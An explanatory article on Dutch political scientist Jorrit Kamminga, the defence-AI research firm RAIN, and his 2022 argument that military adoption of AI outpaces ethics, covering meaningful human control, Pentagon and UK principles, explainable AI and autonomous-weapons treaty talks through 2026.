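# Jorrit Kamminga on the ethics of military AI and autonomous weapons

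## Who is Jorrit Kamminga, and what was RAIN Ethics?

Jorrit Kamminga is a Dutch political scientist who works on conflict and security. He spent most of his career on Afghanistan and the drug trade, turned to artificial intelligence (AI) in the armed forces in 2021, and became director of RAIN Ethics, the ethics division of a small American research firm that tracked the defence-AI business. Military AI includes software that steers drones, sifts surveillance footage, proposes targets to an officer or, when built into a weapon, picks a target and attacks it. The ethical debate is largely about how much of a decision to use force a person has to make, and who is accountable when it goes wrong. Kamminga has written little on the subject. His main complaint is that armed forces are adopting AI much faster than they are working out how to use it ethically.

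### From Afghanistan to defence AI

Kamminga received his doctorate in international relations from the University of Valencia in 2014, with a thesis on drug-producing countries. According to *Jorrit Kamminga*, his author profile on the development website Food for Transformation, he worked as a consultant on the United Nations' World Drug Report in 2015 and 2022. He also guest-edited a 2017 issue of the *Bulletin on Narcotics*, a journal of the UN drugs office (UNODC), on "alternative development", meaning programmes that offer farmers of coca or opium poppy another way to earn a living.

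Kamminga's other subject was Afghanistan, the world's largest opium producer for most of those years. According to a note to Kamminga (2019), in *One Hundred Years of Friendship and Solidarity between Afghanistan and the Netherlands*, he had worked "in and on" the country since 2005. Part of this work was field research for the International Council on Security and Development (ICOS), a think tank founded in 2002 by Norine MacDonald, a Canadian lawyer. ICOS had offices in several capitals and field offices in Lashkar Gah and Kandahar City, at the centre of the southern insurgency. By 2017 Kamminga was advising Oxfam Novib, the Dutch branch of the aid organisation Oxfam, on Afghanistan, and by 2019 he was its policy lead for inclusive peace and security. He also held a fellowship at Clingendael, the Netherlands Institute of International Relations, during this time. Its website, under *Middle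 East & North Africa*, lists him as a senior associate fellow and credits him with a book chapter on women, peace and security in Afghanistan.

Kamminga's link to AI seems to have been Norine MacDonald, who founded both ICOS and RAIN. Nothing in his earlier record points towards the subject. According to MacDonald's biography at The Alphen Group, a network of security experts, she finished a course on AI and business strategy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in September 2020. That same year, she and George Howell, who later ran RAIN's industry arm, wrote a paper on competition in AI and unmanned aircraft. Kamminga, who had worked for MacDonald before, joined RAIN in January 2021. He came to the ethics of military AI from studying a war, and his published biographies mention no background in computing or moral philosophy.

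Kamminga also kept working on his earlier subjects. Ten days after the Taliban took Kabul, Kamminga (2021) argued in *Schriftelijke inbreng voor rondetafelgesprek Tweede Kamercommissie Defensie*, a written submission to the Dutch parliament's defence committee, that two decades of effort had brought peace no closer and that only a political settlement could. He thought the Taliban had advanced so fast mostly by bargaining with local power-holders. He signed as a Clingendael fellow and the author of a new book on the Dutch years in Afghanistan, but did not mention RAIN, where he had worked for more than half a year. Clingendael Spectator's *Jorrit Kamminga*, his author page at the institute's magazine, lists nine articles on Afghanistan, one on Colombia and none on AI.

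In his 2022 essay on AI ethics, Kamminga does not connect his later scepticism about military technology to Afghanistan, though readers might make that connection. He does say there that ethical rules for AI do not settle when it is right to go to war.

### What RAIN sold, and to whom

RAIN stood for "Researching the AI Nexus". The firm was based in Virginia, close to the Pentagon, and had retired senior officers on its advisory board. In a press release of 30 June, RAIN Research Group (2022) presented itself as a startup writing for other startups, venture capital firms, analysts and national security executives.

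Its main products were directories. The RAIN 500, with Kamminga as lead author, mapped the institutions and 500 individuals that the firm thought were shaping defence AI in the United States, and the connections between them. Howell's companion report, the RAIN VC, identified the 40 most important venture capital firms in defence and 150 venture-backed companies with contracts from the Defense Department, the armed services or the intelligence agencies. Many of these companies make "dual-use" products, which have both civilian and military buyers. RAIN also sold two series of market studies on aircraft and other platforms that stay in the stratosphere for long periods, where one of its analysts described the military build-up as "unstoppable".

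The ethics division was smaller. It published 60-second videos and short introductory papers that RAIN called primers, and it advised clients. In a second release, on 25 July, RAIN Research Group (2022) quoted Kamminga as saying the advice would help clients understand the political, legal and ethical arguments and "prepare for the impact of new regulation". In the June release, he had said that AI's effect on defence "mandates a re-examination of the ethics of war". The first quotation describes something close to compliance consulting, while the second describes a research programme. The primers and videos might show which of the two the division mostly did, but they no longer seem to be publicly available. Only RAIN's own publicity and the writing Kamminga signed remain.

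That writing fit poorly with the firm's business. In the July release, for which Kamminga was the press contact, RAIN advertised the venture capital report by saying that the United States had to take up emerging technology "more quickly and effectively" to stay competitive. Two months later, in *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, an essay for the online defence magazine War on the Rocks, Kamminga (2022) argued that a culture of speed, learned from Silicon Valley and dependent on venture capital, was leaving ethics behind. He signed it as director of RAIN Ethics and described RAIN as a research firm on AI and defence, so readers would not have learned that the firm sold guides to the investors and companies in question.

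How far this should lower a reader's trust in him is debatable. The essay contained little to please RAIN's customers, and a firm that wanted only to flatter them would be unlikely to have put its name to it. He opens by granting that the digital transformation of defence will not stop, so he is criticising how it is done rather than hiding an objection to military AI itself. Someone who has spent months mapping the people in an industry may also know better than an outside critic what they respond to.

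However, RAIN also earned money from ethics. An adviser who prepares clients for regulation benefits when regulation looks near, but in September Kamminga saw no political will to turn the Defense Department's ethical principles into law. The two views could be consistent if he expected rules from elsewhere or much later. In the same essay, he names four startups that could supply the military with tools for explaining AI decisions. RAIN tracked companies of this kind, although nothing suggests that any of the four paid it. He also discusses the charge that the Defense Department engages in "ethics-washing", a show of ethical concern for appearances, but does not consider that the same charge could be made against an ethics desk inside a market-research firm.

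### After RAIN Ethics

The firm later took the name RAIN Defense + AI, and its successor business is called RAINCLOUD. IDGA, an organiser of defence conferences, describes the platform RAINCLOUD DEFENSE as a digital business hub with more than 7,000 members and 5,000 companies. MacDonald also set up a consultancy, the Nicholson MacDonald Group, with John Nicholson, a retired general who once commanded the American and NATO forces in Afghanistan. In April 2026 the Nicholson MacDonald Group (2026) reported that the platform had more than 6,600 vetted members in over 100 countries. It also announced a second platform, RAINCLOUD UKRAINA, which would bring foreign companies into Ukraine's reconstruction and was due to launch that June. Neither organisation mentions an ethics division, or ethics at all, when describing the business.

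Kamminga is still attached to the firm. A biographical note from late 2024 lists him as Senior Consultant for Policy at RAINCLOUD, and the April 2026 announcement lists him as the RAINCLOUD GROUP's press contact, without a job title. He was Director of RAIN Ethics when he wrote his essay in 2022, but that title is probably out of date. There is no known announcement that the division closed. It may have lapsed as the firm moved from selling research to running a network.

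### The terms of the debate

An *autonomous weapon* is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Diplomats at the United Nations usually call it a "lethal autonomous weapon". The definition depends on the weapon's function, so even a simple machine can qualify. A ship's defensive gun qualifies when the crew sets it to detect and shoot down incoming missiles automatically, while a far more sophisticated drone does not if a pilot chooses each target.

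A *decision-support system* is software that analyses data and proposes targets or actions to a person, who formally makes the decision. *Controlling Command*, an essay in the US National Defense University's online repository, distinguishes this kind of AI from AI that controls weapons autonomously. The organisers of the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference*, a meeting in The Hague on law, ethics and military AI, noted in the programme that scholars and policymakers had debated AI in weapons for many years, and listed decision support among the more recent applications.

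The word "formally" matters in that definition. Suppose software marks forty buildings as enemy positions, and an officer has half an hour to approve or reject them. A human decides every strike and no autonomous weapon is involved, so rules written only for autonomous weapons would not apply. But with 45 seconds for each building, and perhaps no view of the data behind the list, the officer may be doing little more than passing on the software's choices.

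International talks have concentrated on autonomous weapons. Their main forum is the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty under which states restrict or ban particular arms by adding protocols, such as the one prohibiting lasers designed to blind. States began informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014 and set up a formal group of government experts in 2017. The group works by consensus, which gives any determined state something close to a veto.

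The phrase *meaningful human control* has drawn the most support in those talks. It means that people must keep enough knowledge, time and power over an attack to judge it and answer for it. Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase into use in 2013. Its lack of an agreed legal definition has helped its popularity, because governments that disagree about nearly everything else can endorse it and mean different things by it.

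Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made the best-known early attempt to define meaningful human control in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Some campaigners wanted a commander to have full, up-to-date awareness of the target area and the means to call off an attack at any moment. Horowitz and Scharre compared this standard with the weapons that armies already use and objected that hardly any weapon since the catapult would meet it. An artillery crew cannot see where the shell will land or call it back. They thought that a standard most existing weapons fail does not identify what is new about autonomy.

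They proposed three conditions in its place:

- The people using the weapon make informed, conscious decisions about its use.
- They know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to be sure that the attack is lawful.
- Engineers have designed and tested the weapon so that people can control it, and its operators have had proper training.

The first two conditions keep a person legally and morally responsible for the attack. The third is about safety, because even a well-meaning operator does not control a machine that behaves unpredictably. None of the three requires a human to approve each shot. An automatic gun defending a ship on the open sea could meet them all if its crew is trained and knows what it will fire at. The officer with the forty buildings might well fail the first two, even though a human approves every strike. Classifying a system as an autonomous weapon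 or as decision support therefore doesn't settle whether its use meets the conditions.

Horowitz and Scharre set no threshold for "enough" information, which is a matter of degree. Governments also disagree about whether meaningful human control adds a new duty or only restates what the laws of war already require of commanders. The United States has avoided the term, and Defense Department policy instead uses the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

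### What he has published on military AI

Two texts carry nearly everything Kamminga is known to have argued on the subject:

- *More Than a Bicycle Brake on a Missile*, the War on the Rocks essay of 27 September 2022, which he signed alone.
- *Ukraine: A Living Lab for AI Warfare*, a commentary on AI in the war with Russia, by Fontes and Kamminga (2023). Robin Fontes is a retired US Army major general who, as the security news site OODA Loop notes, last served as deputy commanding general for operations at Army Cyber Command.

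Quotations in RAIN's two 2022 press releases add a few sentences. Kamminga is credited as lead author of the RAIN 500, but it is a directory of other people. The arguments about Ukraine are as much Fontes's as his.

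## Why does he think ethics is losing to speed in military AI?

Kamminga thinks armed forces have adopted the software industry's way of working and, fearing their rivals, see no reason to slow down. In the 2022 essay, he expects AI ethics to be among the first casualties of future wars. He gives several causes in a few paragraphs without separating them, and some are more convincing than others.

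### How the argument runs

Kamminga says that in the decade before 2022, American defence institutions adopted Silicon Valley's quick prototypes, constant software updates and "lean startup" approach, in which a company releases a rough product early and improves it as users react. The armed forces wanted to buy, build and field equipment faster, and they needed startups and venture capital to do it. This approach suits a photo app, whose faults can be fixed in the next update, but faulty targeting software may kill someone before it is fixed. The rush leaves less room for what he calls "ethical due care", the checks that should make a system fair, unbiased and transparent and keep it from causing unintended or disproportionate harm. He wants these in addition to the usual checks for safety and reliability.

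Kamminga thinks militaries set their goals for AI out of fear. The fear comes from "near-peer competition", the rivalry between states of similar strength, chiefly the United States with China and Russia. A military that expects to fight an equal judges every new system by whether it helps to avoid defeat, and considers ethics only as far as it serves that purpose. This is what he means by calling AI ethics a "by-product" of fear. For example, an air force might test its software for bias because biased software misses targets. The testing does some good, but the air force has no reason to continue once it takes more time than it saves.

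Kamminga adds that this fear makes AI-enabled warfare a self-fulfilling prophecy, but he gives the idea only half a sentence and does not explain how it works. Presumably the United States builds AI weapons because it expects China to fight with them, China responds in kind, and each side's expectation is confirmed. But if China would have built these weapons whatever the United States did, American fear was an accurate forecast rather than a self-fulfilling one. Kamminga offers no evidence about Chinese or Russian planning, so this is the weakest part of his argument. He could still be right about the smaller claim that fear made everyone move faster.

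### His evidence, and what came later

Kamminga finds no AI ethics in the kinds of warfare that military planners imagine. He lists network-centric warfare, algorithmic warfare, hyperwar, mosaic warfare and software-defined warfare. Hyperwar is combat so fast that machines make most of the decisions. In mosaic warfare, a commander has many cheap units instead of a few expensive ones and recombines them like tiles as the fight changes. He also finds no AI ethics in Joint All-Domain Command and Control, the Pentagon's effort to link the sensors and weapons of all the services in one network.

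The list is suggestive, but he quotes no document on any of the concepts it names. People who write about how to fight may also leave ethics out because they assume that lawyers and commanders will deal with it later. That may be a bad habit, but it is a different problem from fear of China crowding out ethics. Ethical objections from outside did reach at least one of these concepts when Google pulled out of Project Maven, the Pentagon's main "algorithmic warfare" project, after Google employees protested in 2018.

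Kamminga also cites the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body that Congress set up and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired. Its final report, published in 2021, warned that China could gain a decisive lead in military AI and urged the United States to do better. Kamminga points out that the report's core recommendation was not that the United States get ethical checks in order before designing and fielding more systems. The report did include chapters on trustworthy systems and civil liberties, so his point applies only to the core recommendation, but it fairly describes the commission's priorities.

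The quotation Kamminga relies on most comes from Britain. He writes that the country's new defence AI strategy promised to "enable – rather than constrain" the adoption of AI, and that such statements immediately weaken the force of AI ethics. The sentence he quotes comes from a companion policy statement, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which partly answers his criticism and partly supports it. Right after that sentence, the ministry promises its teams clear frameworks for spotting safety, legal and ethical risks early. It also insists on human involvement in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, and accepts that some ideas may prove impossible to deliver responsibly. However, the ministry also compares AI to electricity. It argues that nobody planning a ship begins by asking whether electricity will make it irresponsible, so planners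 should start from what they want AI to do and leave safety to later processes. It rejects "early self-imposed limitations" as arbitrary and quickly out of date. This is close to the opposite of Kamminga's view that ethical principles should be in the system from the start.

He could have found a better quotation in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) itself. It describes the ministry's "immediate challenge" as ensuring that ethical issues, and the policies and processes around them, do not impede the legitimate and responsible development of AI. This explicitly treats ethics as a possible obstacle. The ministry also wants to tolerate more risk, learn by doing and deploy new algorithms faster than its adversaries, which closely resembles Silicon Valley's method. Yet the same chapter rules out a "race to the bottom" in which states pursue capability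 without safeguards.

However, slogans about speed do not prove that anyone is moving fast. A committee of the UK Parliament later found a gap between the ministry's rhetoric and reality. It said defence still too often treated AI as a novelty, and it wanted faster change. American officials have made the same complaint. According to Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, has said that the department historically used too little AI. Kamminga's evidence is nearly all about what defence institutions say they want. He names no system that was fielded too early and no resulting harm. His case in 2022 was therefore about priorities, and it left open how far practice had followed them.

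The strongest support for his view of priorities came more than three years after he wrote. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads what the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a new AI strategy. The Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins", and tells its leaders to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment". Hegseth does not explain whether that phrase refers to the behaviour of AI models or to agreement within the bureaucracy. The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release. It created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, and it ordered monthly reports on how fast its leading projects deploy. It also wants to copy the commercial AI industry's use of small competing teams. In Air University's *War Department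 SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth presents a team drawn partly from the private sector, which he hopes will attract others from the technology industry.

Hegseth's memo closely fits Kamminga's diagnosis and in one respect goes beyond it. Kamminga more or less assumed that military AI would be made safe and reliable, and worried that it would not also be made ethical. Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", so the pressure for speed now extends to ordinary engineering checks. He still keeps the law as a limit, since the department is to buy AI for "any lawful use". Under the heading of responsible AI, he promises an end to "Utopian Idealism", and the instructions that follow cover ideological bias in models and suppliers' restrictions on military use, but not harm to civilians.

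### The bicycle brake

The essay's title refers to its last line, where Kamminga warns that as long as countries think only about competing militarily, AI ethics will remain the bicycle brakes on a hypersonic missile. He says he is paraphrasing the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote in 1988 that ethics plays the role of a bicycle brake on an intercontinental aeroplane. Beck's remark is now often quoted in AI ethics. MOOC.fi's online course *From principles to doing*, for example, opens with it and then teaches that written guidelines seem to have little effect on how developers behave. Kamminga's essay doesn't cite Beck's work, so he may well have found the remark in that literature.

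In both versions the brake works, but it was designed for a bicycle, which is much slower and lighter. Swapping the aeroplane for a missile makes the picture bleaker, perhaps more than Kamminga intended. Everyone on an airliner would welcome better brakes because they want it to stop eventually, but nobody who launches a missile wants it to slow down. If military AI is like the missile, a stronger brake won't help, because the people in charge would not fit it. Still, the last line is conditional and the title begins with "More Than". He thinks ethics could be something better if governments stopped treating competition as the only thing that matters.

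### Values, soft power and Russian tanks

Kamminga argues that ethics must stop depending on the enemy if it is to be more than a brake. A country should limit its use of AI because of its own values, and keep those limits whatever China or Russia might do. He concedes that moral high ground will not win wars, but argues that a country whose ethics visibly express its values gains soft power, the ability to win others over by attraction instead of force or money. Governments taking this approach would have to look past what he calls short-term alarmist messages about rising competitors.

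These two reasons are in tension. A government that values ethics for its own sake should observe it even when it brings no advantage, but one that values it for soft power is again using ethics to compete, and could drop it once it stopped helping. Kamminga can resolve this by treating soft power as a welcome side effect, and his phrase "spill-over effects" suggests that he does. But a sceptical general who cares only about soft power would then have no reason to keep supporting ethics when that benefit fails to appear.

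Kamminga imagines critics asking what the moral high ground is worth with Russian tanks at your doorstep. He published this seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. He replies that governments need a convincing public diplomacy strategy to show that AI ethics reflects a nation's core values and is much more than a by-product of military strength.

This does not answer the critic, who asked what ethics is worth to a country under attack. Kamminga instead explains how governments should present ethics. Soft power also takes years to build, which is too slow for a country that may be invaded within days.

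Kamminga could have given a better reply, which is that a country fighting for its life usually depends on weapons and money from abroad, and may lose both if its conduct disgusts the voters who pay for them. The UK Ministry of Defence similarly warns, in the policy statement he quotes against it, that the armed forces risk losing public consent, and with it their ability to operate, if they ignore public concerns about AI. This argument appeals to self-interest, which is probably why it would persuade a defence ministry. Kamminga could also have replied that not every country faces invasion. His essay is mostly about the United States, which has no hostile army on its border and far more time to test what it buys than Ukraine or Estonia would have. An emergency may justify haste by the country facing it, but it doesn't automatically justify haste by the United States.

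### Is going slower the more ethical course?

Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London supports the diagnosis in her 2025 essay *On the new demise of ethics*. She calls AI's emphasis on speed "utterly incompatible" with ethical deliberation, and treats "move fast and break things", once a Silicon Valley motto, as an ideology spreading into defence. She also recalls a 2024 panel in Washington where the head of an AI targeting company said that people like him were the real peace activists. In her reconstruction, he reasoned that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones, and took for granted that the responsible powers would use them responsibly.

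Kamminga blames rivalry, but Schwarz blames a habit of thought that has been growing since the 1950s, in which people treat moral questions as calculations. They weigh the number of civilians at risk against the military gain, then approve or reject the attack. Anyone who reasons like this has already turned the people on the screen into data, and a machine can do the calculation faster. If she is right, the problem would outlast the competition with China. Her view would also undermine part of Kamminga's remedy. He thinks engineers can code human values into AI and that this gets us halfway, but Schwarz would say that values in code are no longer ethics.

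She and Kamminga are also talking about different kinds of speed. He mainly means how fast armed forces buy and field technology, while she largely means how fast an operator has to decide about a target. One can be fast while the other is slow. A military could spend ten years testing a ship's gun that fires in a fraction of a second, which leaves no time to deliberate during the shot but plenty beforehand. It could also rush out a planning tool that officers then use without time pressure.

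Lukas Filler builds on this possibility in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a 2026 chapter from a US defence institute for Asia-Pacific security. He notes that telegraphs, radios and intercontinental missiles all shortened the time for decisions, and that commanders coped by deciding more in advance. With AI they can do the same through testing, limits on what a system may attack, and rules about who authorises it.

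Filler also makes the case against restraint. Political philosophers speak of "dirty hands" when a leader has to do harm to prevent something worse and remains answerable for it. People usually apply the idea to those who use force, but Filler applies it to a commander who sticks with a slower or less discriminating human process when a more precise and tightly constrained AI system is available. Filler argues that this commander accepts deaths he could have avoided and is answerable for them.

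That is a serious objection to banning military AI, but Kamminga does not want a ban. He wants armed forces to take more care as they adopt it, and the objection works against that only if someone already knows that the new system is more precise. Filler himself shows how hard that is to know. He describes an algorithm that learned to recognise hostile behaviour in cities and is then used in the countryside, where the same behaviour is ordinary civilian life. It works as specified but picks out the wrong people. He also warns that the urge to keep pace can leave too little time for testing and ethical reflection, and accepts that a simple, predictable system may be ethically better than an advanced one that nobody understands. James Giordano and Elise Annett add in *Controlling Command* that an illusion of precision can hide moral disengagement.

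There is still real disagreement about how much harm waiting does. Suppose a new targeting aid would spare a third of the civilians whom current methods kill, and proper testing takes six months. In the middle of a war, more civilians would die during those six months, so a commander might reasonably field the system early and watch it closely. The case for speed is therefore strongest for armies that are already fighting. It is much weaker for the peacetime procurement that Kamminga was mostly writing about, where a six-month delay does almost no harm. Hegseth overrides this distinction by telling the department to weigh risks "as if we were at war".

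### Can people choose differently?

Kamminga concludes that no technical fix will save ethics, so people have to decide where to draw the line on AI in defence and choose "AI for good" over "AI for bad". He does not say where he would draw that line or name any weapon or use he would rule out.

The larger difficulty is that Kamminga calls human beings the only hope after spending an essay explaining why they choose badly, which comes close to restating the problem. Suppose the United States and China would each prefer to test their systems properly if the other did too, but each fears being the only one to wait. Both will hurry, and neither will get what it wanted. Telling either government to take ethics seriously changes nothing, because it may do so already and still not dare to slow down. To slow down, each needs some assurance about the other, or a reason to be careful that does not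 depend on the other. Kamminga half concedes the point when he writes that conflicting geopolitical and military interests will continue to keep ethics out of defence.

With his appeal to values, he at least tries to give a reason that does not depend on the rival, and competition leaves more room for choice than the simple model suggests. An army can take some care and lose little or no advantage, since it gains nothing from software that misidentifies its targets. Governments facing much the same rivals have also chosen differently. Britain wrote ethical principles for military AI in 2022 after consulting more than 100 experts, and in *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) its Ministry of Defence was still assessing how well it puts responsible AI into practice. Hegseth chose to treat certification as an obstacle. Nothing China did forced him to, and another secretary could choose otherwise. But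 a choice that depends only on who is in office is easy to reverse. Hegseth's department, which now wants to clear such obstacles away, adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, when China was already its main rival.

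## Does he think principles, treaties or human control can restrain military AI?

Kamminga thinks principles, treaties and human control can each help a little, but he doubts that any of them can restrain states that fear one another. In the 2022 essay, he writes that neither international legislation nor ethical regulation offers a "silver bullet". He writes most about ethical principles, which governments were then adopting, much less about treaties, and only half a sentence about human control.

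### Four uses for a set of principles

He is referring to the five principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in February 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Staff must use judgement and remain answerable for what a system does. They must also try to reduce unintended bias, understand how the system was built, test it for defined uses, and be able to switch it off if it does something unintended. NATO adopted similar principles in October 2021 and Britain in June 2022. Kamminga points out that none of the three gave anyone the authority to enforce them.

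Kamminga sees four roles that such principles might play. They might be a stopgap until legislators turn them into law. They might replace law, as a kind of self-regulation or even a call for deregulation. They might lead the department to demand trustworthy and explainable products from its suppliers. Other countries might also copy them. He does not say which of these he expects, and some conflict with each other. For example, if principles substitute well for law, legislators have less reason to pass laws.

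In 2022 he saw no bureaucratic or political will to make the principles law. In January 2023 the department wrote them into its directive on autonomy in weapons. The directive binds the department's staff, but a defense secretary can rewrite it without asking Congress. A Senate panel has since approved rules on the subject, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but this is an early step in what Kamminga called a long legislative process. Any new rules would also reach a bureaucracy under orders to adopt AI faster. In *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, Weaver (2026) reported in June that the president had given this order to the military and the national security agencies.

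Kamminga's hope that other countries would copy the principles rests partly on trade. A government that cares little about AI ethics may still have to take it seriously if it buys its systems from countries that do. A country buying American drones might have to accept the testing and record-keeping that come with them. But this works only if the seller insists on such conditions and the buyer has no other supplier, and Turkish and Chinese companies also export armed drones.

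### Can a promise made for show still bind?

Kamminga grants that one could dismiss the principles as "ethics-washing", but he argues that publishing them had an effect whatever the motive, because of their "performativity". Philosophers call a statement performative when making it does something as well as describing something. Someone who says "I promise", for example, takes on an obligation even if they said it only to look good. Kamminga says the department's public commitment likewise "arguably" forces it to report on its progress and to answer for any gap between its principles and its conduct. Because of the principles, a journalist who found an untested targeting tool in use could not only call it reckless but also point out that the department broke its own rule.

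This is a reasonable argument, but it depends on outsiders keeping track of what the department has promised, and Kamminga himself missed an important plan. He wrongly writes that there had been no public statements about implementing the principles. The department had released its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway on 22 June 2022, three months before his essay, according to FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022). Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the 47-page plan, which set goals and estimated timelines in six areas, from governance to the workforce. Kamminga's next sentence is also hard to reconcile with his claim, since it praises guidelines that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, had published in November 2021 to put the principles into practice.

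Perhaps he meant that nobody had shown results. The Pathway contained few, since a plan is only a further promise. Even so, it would have been the best available test of his argument. According to FCW, officials across the department had six months to report any significant barriers to carrying out the plan, and a year to report their best examples, the ways systems had failed and how to reduce the risks. So the department did take on a duty to report, much as Kamminga's argument predicts. But the reports were to go to its own chief digital and AI officer, which is a much weaker duty than telling the public about failures. The Pathway would have been a good example for Kamminga's complaint, elsewhere in the essay, that work on AI ethics in defence is inward-looking and lacks transparency.

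### What became of the American principles

The principles survived the change of administration in January 2025, at least on paper. In an instruction on using AI for public affairs, the Department of Defense cites an executive order that Donald Trump signed that month, but still refers staff to the 2020 principles and the Pathway. It also repeats the first principle's wording about "appropriate levels of judgment and care". However, the instruction covers press work, which is very different from choosing targets.

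Pete Hegseth then left the principles out of his AI strategy of January 2026. He ordered that contracts for AI services allow "any lawful use". Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) interprets this to mean that AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to all use of force, not the stricter one the department had set for autonomy. Yet Hegseth did not expressly cancel the older policy on human control, so commanders could interpret it differently or ignore it.

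Hegseth also told the chief digital and AI officer, whose office was supposed to collect the Pathway's reports on failures, to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memo. The people responsible for the principles now have different orders, though the principles may still be in force.

This weakens Kamminga's argument about public promises, though it does not refute it. Reporters noticed when a new strategy left out the department's ethics because the department had once announced them so publicly. But Kamminga wrote that the commitment "forces" the department to be accountable, and Hegseth accepted the bad press. A public promise restrains officials who mind looking inconsistent, so it does little to restrain a successor who considers the promise a mistake and is happy to say so.

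His expectation about suppliers has held up less well. Kamminga thought the principles might make the department strict with AI companies about ethics. Hegseth instead wants models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military use. Kamminga was right that a large customer can shape what companies offer, but he did not consider that such a customer might use this power to remove a supplier's ethical limits.

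### Why explainable AI is not enough

Kamminga was most interested in products that use "explainable AI", a group of methods for showing how a system reached its conclusion. Many AI systems are "black boxes", meaning that users see the answer but not the reasons for it. An explanation tool might highlight the parts of a drone image that led the software to label a vehicle as a tank. If it highlights the surrounding snow, engineers know something is wrong. Kamminga names CalypsoAI, Fiddler AI, Robust Intelligence and TruEra as companies whose products the military could add to its systems, and mentions research by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency. Such tools can also check for bias, mistakes and hostile interference.

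He gives two reasons for caution. Researchers were still working out what explainable AI is, which made it hard for a government to require it by law. Explanations might also never guarantee ethical use, because battlefields are too complex and unpredictable. The second reason is more important, though he does not develop it. Suppose the software correctly identifies an army truck and accurately shows that it relied on the truck's shape. The officer still can't tell from this explanation whether the truck is carrying shells or a family fleeing the fighting, or whether destroying it is worth the danger to the people nearby.

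Kamminga says these tools would have great potential to solve ethical challenges, especially if they became mandatory, but he has already explained why making them mandatory is difficult. A government could instead require something narrower, such as a record of the data behind each proposed target, without waiting for researchers to agree on a general definition. That would also help with the "information asymmetries" he complains about, in which governments know more than parliaments, and parliaments more than citizens. An explanation on an operator's screen would reduce these asymmetries only if someone kept it and an outsider could later ask to see it.

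### Britain's slower attempt

Britain has done more to turn its principles into routine procedures. The UK Ministry of Defence issued detailed rules in 2024, and 17 organisations under it, from the Army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, have each named a senior officer for responsible AI. Every year these officers must state whether their organisation follows the rules and provide auditable evidence. An ethics panel that includes outside critics had met ten times by October 2025, when the ministry published a summary of the officers' findings.

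The ministry says its progress is at "a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, but many had not, although a minority did not use AI yet. The officers asked for dedicated support teams and more people with the right skills. They do not test or certify systems, so an officer who vouches for an organisation relies on its engineers' reports. The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it bases this on statements by the officials in charge of that governance.

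Still, this is close to what Kamminga meant by turning principles into "meaningful practical arrangements", and it came from a government he had criticised. The ministry now argues that its rules speed up adoption, because project teams and companies know what they have to prove. That is plausible, and if true, the conflict between speed and ethics is less severe than he thought, at least in procurement. But the ministry's evidence is mostly that its own teams and industry welcomed the policy. Outsiders cannot tell from the summary whether the rules have ever stopped a project.

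### Treaties

Kamminga is not against treaties, but in 2022 he did not expect one on autonomous weapons. He wrote that around 30 countries wanted a pre-emptive ban but no credible text was in sight. The biggest military powers preferred new guidelines, more research or the status quo, so development went on "virtually unhindered by an ethical debate".

His figure of 30 counted only states that wanted a ban, so it understates support for new law. Many more governments would accept a treaty that permitted some autonomous weapons under conditions. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count halfway through a conference in Geneva in November 2026. Votes in the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, also suggest wider support. In December 2024 the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons,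 with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted in favour, but a year later it voted against a similar resolution.

Within months, the United States issued the kind of guidelines that Kamminga expected the major powers to prefer. Its Political Declaration on responsible military use of AI and autonomy, launched in February 2023, is not legally binding. Nearly 60 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It contains much the same measures as the Pentagon's principles, including testing, senior oversight and the ability to switch a system off, so for a while other states did copy the American model. The first version also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the United States removed that clause before other governments endorsed the text in November 2023.

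The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) drew wide support at first. About 60 states, including the United States and China, endorsed a "call to action" at the first one, in The Hague in February 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 states endorsed a "blueprint for action", but China did not. At the third summit, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending signed the summit's document, and neither the United States nor China did. The later documents were more detailed, so some governments may have objected to the detail rather than the idea. That would suggest that states find principles easy to endorse when those principles require little of them.

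An expert commission, set up on Dutch initiative at the first summit, published *Responsible by Design* in September 2025. The report calls for responsibility to be built into military AI throughout a system's life, much as Kamminga had. His 2022 essay came before the summits and the Political Declaration, and it does not name the CCW.

The CCW, the UN weapons convention, works by consensus. On 21 November 2026, its 128 parties agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration of an international instrument" on autonomous weapons, as the conference president, Julien Thoni, put it in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They left open whether the instrument will be legally binding. Some states had objected to the word "negotiate".

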